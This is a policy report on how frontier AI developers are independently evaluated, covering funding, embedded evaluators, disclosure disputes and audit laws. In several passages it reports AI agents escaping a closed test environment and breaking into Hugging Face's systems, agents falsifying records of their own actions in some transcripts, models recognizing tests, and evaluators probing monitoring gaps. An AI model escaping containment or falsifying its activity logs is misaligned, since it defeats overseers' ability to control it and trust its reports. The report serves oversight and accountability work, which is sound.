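Donors have their own interests and opinions, and an evaluator with one very large donor may hesitate to disappoint it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Such a donor has less obvious reason than a developer to want a model to pass, but its priorities can determine which risks anyone studies. A foundation that worries mostly about rogue AI, for example, may not pay for tests of the medical advice that models give.

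Funding evaluators through donations also leaves developers free to choose who evaluates them. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but Anthropic chose to invite METR. In November, OpenAI picked four evaluators to work with its internal systems. Mowshowitz thought all four were good picks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and they probably were. But a developer that wanted more lenient evaluators could have picked them instead.

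A government can hire its own testers, as Britain has, or pay private ones. The developer then has no financial hold over the evaluator. A government can also pass a law that takes away the developer's power to choose its evaluator. But governments cut budgets and change priorities, and salary caps make it hard for them to compete with AI companies for staff. Taxpayers would also be paying to check a product that its developer profits from.

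### A pooled fund

A pooled fund collects money from developers and chooses the evaluators. In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a proposal for leading developers to contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that was $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and each company's evaluators would change periodically.

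That rate now looks low, because a company would have to make capital investments of $400 billion a year for its contribution to match the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to spend on its work with Accenture. The proposal was also voluntary, so a company that disliked the evaluators' findings could stop contributing.

Uma Kalkar and three colleagues want the law to require developers to pay into a fund for evaluation. Their November 2026 paper, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argues that developers should pay because they create the risks, profit from the products and know most about the dangers. The authors work for organizations in the evaluation business, which could benefit from such a fund, but their proposal is the most detailed so far.

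Under the plan, a fund administrator charges each company a fee that depends on how much evaluation its models need, and smaller companies pay less. Companies pay in advance, so they can't withhold money after a bad report. A public body approves the budget and the fees. Neither the companies nor the evaluators help govern the fund.

When a model needs testing, evaluators bid by submitting a plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects bids that fall short on expertise, security or staffing, then compares the prices of the rest. If several evaluators qualify, the committee rotates the work among them or holds a competition. The developer can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.

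The fund pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it delivers its final assessment. It checks whether the evaluator followed its plan and had competent staff. It pays nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures, since a bonus for failures would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate. The fund also keeps a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block these repeats.

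That reserve brings the plan closer to what Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat. However, the fund would release it only in response to documented risks or doubts about the evidence, whereas the engineers in Gujarat chose measurements at random. The separate body that licenses evaluators would review some of their work at random, but reviewing a report is a weaker check than repeating the test.

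Kalkar and colleagues draw on five existing arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls the examiners |
|---|---|---|
| US accounting oversight board | Public companies and brokers, by law | The board inspects auditors, but each company hires its own |
| UK "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about removed posts | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | Trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early |
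| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Brands that sign up, on a sliding scale | The Accord's own organization |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry | Committees separate from the funders |

None of these is a complete model for the proposed fund. The accounting board's way of collecting money is the closest match, but its levy pays for checking the auditors, and companies still choose and pay for their own audits. Meta can't take back what it has put into the Oversight Board's trust, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money. The Accord depends on brands agreeing to join. The Gujarat experiment tested assigning examiners and paying them from a pool, but it did so with factories whose emissions anyone with the right equipment could measure.

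Choosing an evaluator through bids, committee votes and objections could also be too slow. Developers release models every few months, and the selection could easily take longer than the testing. The fund could approve a list of evaluators in advance and assign the next one in line, but evaluators would then be less well matched to the models they test.

A fund also shifts the choice of evaluator from developers to a committee. If the committee's members come from the same small community as the developers and the leading evaluators, they may keep picking people who think as they do. A bad choice by the committee would affect every developer's models, not just one developer's.

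### Scholl, Freedman and the market for verifiers

Some supporters of private evaluation want evaluators to compete for developers' business. Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess AI systems. As Scholl summarizes the proposal, the government would set safety outcomes and license the IVOs. Developers could volunteer for certification in return for partial protection from lawsuits. An IVO could lose its license if its clients failed to meet the outcomes.

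Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that belong to politics. Competition is also supposed to improve the tests. This is attractive where experts disagree about what to measure, because a single official method could be wrong for years, while competing firms could try several. A government that finds it hard to hire AI experts would only have to describe the result it wanted.

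Scholl doubts that facts stay out of politics so easily, and gives vaccines as an example. Scholl's stronger objection is that IVOs would probably enforce only the legal minimum and compete on speed and price, because developers want tests that are quick, cheap and easy to pass. In many markets buyers would push back, as they would if a building were a fire risk. But some AI buyers might see light oversight as a sign that the company concentrates on useful features, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

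Freedman's answer to this is the threat of losing a license, which could work for harms that appear quickly and often. If a certified chatbot kept giving dangerous medical advice, the government could see which IVO had approved it. The threat is weak for rare disasters, because an IVO could earn fees for ten years before one of its mistakes became visible, as the rating agencies did. Revoking its license at that point would do little good.

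Assigning independent verification organizations (IVOs) at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. This leaves Freedman's side with a dilemma, because evaluators compete to please developers who can choose them but have less reason to improve if they are assigned at random.

The pooled fund would partly solve this problem, because evaluators would compete for the approval of a committee that has no model to sell. This works only if the committee can tell good evaluators from bad ones. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare an auditor's readings with their own. In AI, a committee could plant flaws in models and see which evaluators found them. Kalkar and colleagues set aside money for testing evaluators' proficiency. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones,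 so a good score wouldn't guarantee good work on a real model. But the committee would have good reason not to rehire an evaluator that kept missing them.

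## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Planted flaws can show how well an evaluator tests models, but some risks depend on the company as much as on the model. For example, developers use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and an outsider testing remotely can't tell whether anyone would notice if an agent misbehaved.

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. These embedded evaluators are outsiders with access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and seven colleagues, points out that other industries already have embedded inspectors. The US government stations at least two at every nuclear plant and keeps examiners inside the largest banks. Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, but AI evaluators need an invitation from the company.

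Embedded evaluators can learn far more than people who only send questions to a model, but they also depend more on the developer. It issues their laptops, decides which staff they may talk to, and checks what they take out of the building. After months of working alongside its staff, they may also come to share the developer's assumptions.

### What evaluators can learn inside

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a closed-off environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release, which is too late if a model causes harm while only the company is using it.

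Training can also remove evidence that a model recognizes when it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues report that, during one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. If later training taught a model to stop saying such things, the released version could look better without behaving any better. Evaluators who can test versions saved during training could see the change.

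Some faults are hard to find without knowing how a company's systems fit together. METR called one weakness in Anthropic's monitoring "highly non-obvious" to anyone who lacked that knowledge.

Having evaluators work inside the company can also benefit developers. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can protect its secrets better when evaluators use its laptops in its offices than when it gives them remote access, because attackers can steal passwords. Evaluators may also save the company money by finding weaknesses before they lead to incidents. OpenAI, for example, says the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and was very costly.

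Apollo wants to do this kind of work, and its chief executive and head of research commented on Charnock and colleagues' paper, so neither source is neutral. But METR found real weaknesses at both Anthropic and OpenAI when it worked there, which supports their main point.

### The engagements so far

The table compares three finished engagements with two of the four that OpenAI announced in November 2026.

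| Engagement | Evaluators and time inside | Access | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One, for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's agents | Included in METR's wider risk report, with some details removed |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident, July and August 2026 | Three, for six days | Transcripts and agents' messages, but not the model involved | Detailed, with redactions by OpenAI |
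| METR and Redwood's pilot review at OpenAI, July 21 to August 11, 2026 | Two, over about three weeks | Code, documents and some staff | Broad summary, with undisclosed redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six, for four months | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can discuss |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | A handful of models and OpenAI's own behavioral tests | One report, covering released models only |

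METR's evaluator at Anthropic attacked part of the monitoring system to see what it would miss. One of the bugs this exposed had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day. The exercise tested whether the monitors raised an alarm, but apparently not whether anyone responded in time.

The Hugging Face investigation had too much material for its staff to read. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters. The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages that the agents had posted to a shared board. Three people each reading a message every ten seconds, eight hours a day for six days, would have read about 4% of the messages.

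The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who found the agents' work "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." The investigators also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified the record of what they did.

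The pilot review was a separate exercise, although it involved the same two nonprofits in the same summer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. One weakness the reviewers found could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers told CNA that they had not verified the fixes.

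OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary. The public learned more from the Hugging Face report, even though the Hugging Face investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data and the pilot reviewers could examine internal code and documents. Greater access does little for the public if evaluators have to give up the right to describe what they found.

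OpenAI's other two November agreements are with METR and Goodfire, and it has described their terms more vaguely. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. A second METR assessment, of monitoring, will go ahead only if METR and OpenAI agree on its scope.

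Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Its work may be very useful to OpenAI, which is a reason to count it more as engineering help than as independent evaluation.

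Payment arrangements also differ. METR told CNBC that it took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, isn't taking any for its pilot either, though OpenAI will cover the computing and equipment. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) says OpenAI contracted Apollo but doesn't give the price. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators.

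### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues identify seven things for a developer and an evaluator to settle in advance: scope, information, duration, timing, terms, disclosure and escalation.

They want evaluators to examine at least three areas. The first is monitoring, including whether people respond to alarms quickly enough to prevent harm. The second is the controls that limit what agents can do when monitoring fails, such as sandboxes and restricted passwords. The third is alignment, which means whether a model behaves as its developer intends, both during training and afterwards. Monitoring has had the most attention so far and controls the least, perhaps because developers are nervous about showing outsiders exactly how their controls work.

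Evaluators need information from a company's systems, staff and documents so that they can check each source against the others. If a policy says that the company reviews every alarm but an engineer admits that the queue is too long, evaluators can check the logs to see whether every alarm was reviewed. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refuses a request should give the evaluator a specific reason.

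An evaluation can last for a fixed period, run until the evaluators have answered agreed questions, or continue indefinitely. A fixed period is easier to plan, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something. If the developer chooses the date, it can invite evaluators when it expects to look good. Scheduled visits, visits after an incident and surprise inspections would reduce that problem.

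Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation because a company's agents and monitors change so often that last month's result may be out of date. This is a strong argument, but they acknowledge that evaluators can become less independent if they stay at a company for a long time. They suggest rotating evaluators or asking colleagues who don't work at the developer to review the findings.

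There may not be enough evaluators to place a team inside every AI company. A team the size of Apollo's at each of the five developers METR has worked with would require 30 people, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Rotating evaluators would require more people.

The agreement should include rules that protect the developer's confidential information, and it should protect the evaluator from lawsuits over permitted testing. Evaluators should also control their own reports and keep any right they have to blow the whistle.

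Disclosure of a review can range from nothing to a full report. Charnock and colleagues consider a middle option, stating only that a review took place, but warn that readers may wrongly assume the findings were good. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months, followed by the developer's plan for fixing the problems evaluators found. They also discuss exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the company could then use it when the findings were worst.

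If the developer ignores a serious finding, an evaluator may need to escalate it. METR's public account of its pilot at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does describe one. Transluce can take disagreements to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete, unredacted findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is part of OpenAI's own foundation. Charnock and colleagues would eventually like the most serious unresolved cases to go to a government.

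### "Employee-like access"

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access at his company.

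Two months later, OpenAI's agreements fell well short of that. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

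Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees the Apollo evaluators can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying the program also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

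Part of OpenAI's reply is reasonable, since few employees can see everything and a company that has never hosted such a program may want to start small. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. But employees can normally message any colleague without telling management first, and they don't usually leave after six weeks. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

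Anthropic's pledge is harder to judge because, in September, the company was still working out what evaluators from Accenture's Faculty business would be able to see and how they would report it. But its promise of ongoing access was more specific than Altman's, so outsiders will at least be able to compare the terms with that promise.

### The October dispute over editorial control

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as of October 5. The companies reportedly feared losing trade secrets. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

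Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It had told returning evaluators that they controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other.

That exception matters because a new evaluator has the least experience of standing up to the company and, if Faculty counts as new, the exception covers Anthropic's best-funded evaluator. Anthropic's worry that newcomers might misunderstand its systems justifies a right to comment, and perhaps to publish a rebuttal, but not a right to approve the report.

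OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions. The pilot review that summer was an exception, because METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI had also published principles for outside evaluators, which included time to fix problems before publication. A limited delay makes sense for security holes, since attackers can also read the reports.

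Apollo later negotiated more precise rules with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

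Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, and a careful evaluator would want to check such statements anyway. But employees' accounts are the only evidence of some things, such as a manager's remark that a test could wait until after the launch.

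Evaluators may also restrain themselves for reasons that better redaction rules wouldn't remove. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, apart from these edits. But they also said some of their choices reflected a fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

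### A finding that is also a trade secret

Trade secrets are a real concern, and a hypothetical case helps show how much secrecy they justify. An evaluator finds that a developer cut its training costs by a third by having a copy of the model grade the model's answers, and that in 4% of the cases the evaluator checked, the copy gave full marks to an answer that hid a mistake. Rivals would very much want to know about the cheaper method, and the public has good reason to want to know that training rewarded the model for hiding mistakes.

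The evaluator could report that a grading method had rewarded hidden mistakes in 4% of the cases the evaluator checked, without saying how the method works or how much it saves. That would tell readers most of what matters about the risk while giving rivals little they could use. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold those details, but not the finding itself.

The evidence is harder to separate from confidential details. The evaluator could safely say how many cases it checked, but examples of graded answers might reveal the method. If it withheld them, readers would have to trust its description unless someone else with access, such as a second evaluator or a government body, confirmed it.

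The rules at different companies would treat this finding differently. Amodei's proposal allows a developer to remove commercially sensitive information but not a finding that is simply unfavorable. This finding is both sensitive and unfavorable, so whether the developer could remove it depends largely on who decides. Apollo could say that redactions had weakened its case. Transluce couldn't publish the result if the developer had used the method only on an internal model. Under the summer pilot's terms, readers might never know that anything was missing.

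A company may worry less about what evaluators publish than about them taking what they learn to a competitor. For example, someone who has learned how OpenAI trains its models could use that knowledge at Anthropic. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators as they work, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They note that, with strict enough rules, evaluators could in some respects be less of a risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to leave for a rival immediately.

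### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, which is why OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 caused such concern. All three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Korbak and Mikita Balesni blame their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that explanation and said it was committed to embedding evaluators and was completing contracts with them.

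Both accounts could be true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something useful. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI treated the three fairly without knowing what they shared. Even if the firings were fair, they may have a lasting effect. Balesni says former colleagues feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside evaluators.

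Balesni also described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, and Balesni said that colleagues had no good answer when asked why the negotiations were necessary. After OpenAI announced its November agreements, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The terms that evaluators have published support the former employees' complaint about access, though people who have just lost their jobs may be bitter.

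OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and promising not to punish them for sharing it. Evaluators would learn more, and OpenAI could more easily show that any later dismissal was for another reason.

### Apollo's complaint in December

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during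 ongoing talks.

Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it isn't clear exactly what they disagree about. But Apollo agreed to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that it would be visible in their reasoning. Even complete access to one training run could settle only the first claim, and only for one model. Evidence for the third has to come from the models that OpenAI's staff are using.

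In a memo that Infobae describes, Nightingale similarly concluded that the access was insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluation programs "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

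Apollo criticized OpenAI in public while it still needed the company's cooperation, which is also some evidence against the idea that dependence silences evaluators. It would be more useful for Apollo to report that it couldn't tell, because OpenAI didn't show it enough, than to publish a reassuring report based on a single training run. OpenAI can still give Apollo more access before Apollo finishes.

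## Audit laws, licensing and government evaluators

Apollo and OpenAI disagree about how much access OpenAI promised, and no regulator has the job of settling it. An evaluator under contract gets the access the developer agreed to, and has to stay on good terms with the developer to get another contract. In October 2026, METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A government could give evaluators a legal right to the access they need. It could also revoke the license of an evaluator that does bad work, and have somebody check the other evaluators.

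### What a law can add to a contract

Kalkar and colleagues describe how compelled access might work. Before testing, an evaluator would list the information it needs, and an oversight body would decide whether the request was reasonable. The company could offer an alternative. If the two sides disagreed, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large online platforms. A contract could also provide for arbitration, but a developer could refuse to sign it.

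A legal right to information doesn't guarantee access to it. Michigan's auditor general once asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an algorithm the agency used. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to supply it completely or on time, which delayed later audits. A law therefore has to bind whoever holds the information, which in AI is usually the developer. Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable verdict, so that a company can't pass by withholding documents.

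Licensing gives the state some power over evaluators that is outside developers' control. Scholl objected that the threat of losing a license is weak when disasters are rare, because an evaluator's mistake may take years to show. California's new law partly addresses this by directing the state to consider conflicts of interest, false statements, missing documentation and lapses in cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend an evaluator (enacted text in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An inspector can find these problems in a few weeks, though an evaluator with none of them can still run poor tests.

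Somebody therefore has to check the tests themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the US accounting oversight board. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They want it to be private so that its rules can keep up with the industry. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar body that would examine a random selection of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one that failed repeatedly would get no new assignments.

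Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and other evaluators, which would get more business if audits became common. Those evaluators would also have to submit to the proposed oversight, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the proposal. Staffing is a more practical problem, because a body that audits the auditors would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists whose work it checks.

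### How much an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company. At the top level, AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

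Suppose a developer says that its monitoring covers every AI agent it runs. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor and accept the company's list of agents. At AAL-2, the auditor would also check internal records and interview staff to see whether the list was complete. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had prepared convincing false records.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's later work inside Anthropic and OpenAI had some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal systems, but it covered only a small part of each company. Even the best audits available today therefore rely partly on the developer's honesty, and a law that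 required an "audit" without specifying the depth could result in audits that only reach AAL-1.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. A new model or a change to the monitoring software could invalidate a finding within days.

### Laws passed and laws pending

As of early December 2026, no American law requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Illinois will be the first state to require them, in 2028. The table compares the main rules.

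| Rule | Status | Who must be assessed | By whom and how often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Nobody | State-designated evaluators, when a company hires one | Evaluator can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026, bans unregistered auditors from 2029 | Nobody | Registered auditors | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |
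| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits begin January 1, 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor the developer retains, every year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody | Up to five approved evaluators in a pilot | None for staying out |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025, voluntary | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
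| FRONTIER Act | Pending in Congress | Very large frontier developers | Federally licensed evaluators, every six months | Government could block a dangerous model |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | The six companies that signed | Outside auditors, due by December 31, 2026 | None |

California's SB 813 lets the state designate qualified evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs). It explicitly doesn't require any company to hire one, and it gives IVOs no right to enter a company. Developers can pay their own IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

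The law's main reward for companies shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. In an early version, a developer with a certified model would have had a defense against lawsuits over harm the model caused. Under a later version, courts would only have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could have disproved this. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The change makes it harder for a company to escape liability by shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it also gives companies less reason to hire any evaluator.

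AB 1405 applies more narrowly, to audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or audit anything they were responsible for at the company within the past 12 months. The bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

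Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered the state to move faster than either law requires. It must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, covers developers that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A capable model trained more efficiently could fall below the computing threshold. A covered developer's auditor must understand frontier safety, and neither may have a financial interest in the other (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer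 must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

The bigger limitation is that each developer writes the safety framework it is audited against, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The law requires the developer to follow its framework, and the auditor checks whether it has "substantially complied" with the law. An auditor could find that Anthropic had applied its threshold for new biological weapons exactly as written without asking whether the threshold made sense. The audit is still useful, because companies do break their own rules.

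The fines are also small. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is 1.5% of what Anthropic expects to invest each year in its work with Accenture. If a serious audit cost more than the fine, a company that cared only about money would skip it, though it would then have to explain itself to customers and possibly to a court. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed. They may have wanted their less careful rivals to face the same duty, or thought the duty was easy to meet.

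**Connecticut and other states.** In Connecticut's voluntary pilot, evaluators assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit. The shared standards make the pilot closer to Merton's universalism than the Illinois law, under which each company applies its own standards. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license.

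The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale dangers. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few specialists.

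The AI Act is much stronger than the code. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model, demand access to it, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. None of the American rules in the table gives anyone comparable access today.

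**Congress and the White House.** The FRONTIER Act would require an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department. As introduced, it would also have barred states from imposing new auditing duties on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's November 19 revision would instead let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Transformer reported in December that the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. If the bill doesn't pass in December, it will expire with this Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January.

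Companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to hire outside auditors, set up internal oversight teams, and have a board committee read both groups' reports, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards those controls must meet.

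### What California's experts recommended

Newsom also asked four outside experts to advise the state on stronger laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed evaluators would have sufficient access to models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could order a developer to shut down a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court.

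These recommendations would fix several weaknesses in the laws above. If regulators saw unredacted findings, a developer could keep trade secrets from its rivals without hiding bad results from the state. State standards would replace the ones each company sets for itself. The report also suggests that California consider assigning evaluators to companies, which would prevent developers from choosing a lenient one.

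The report recommends funding a public computing program with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors. This could backfire, because the surcharge would make audits more expensive and give any company that can choose its audit another reason to prefer a shallow one to a thorough one. A charge based on a company's revenue wouldn't have this effect.

None of this is law. The legislature returns on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but CalMatters quotes no similar promise from him about mandatory audits.

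### Government institutes as testers

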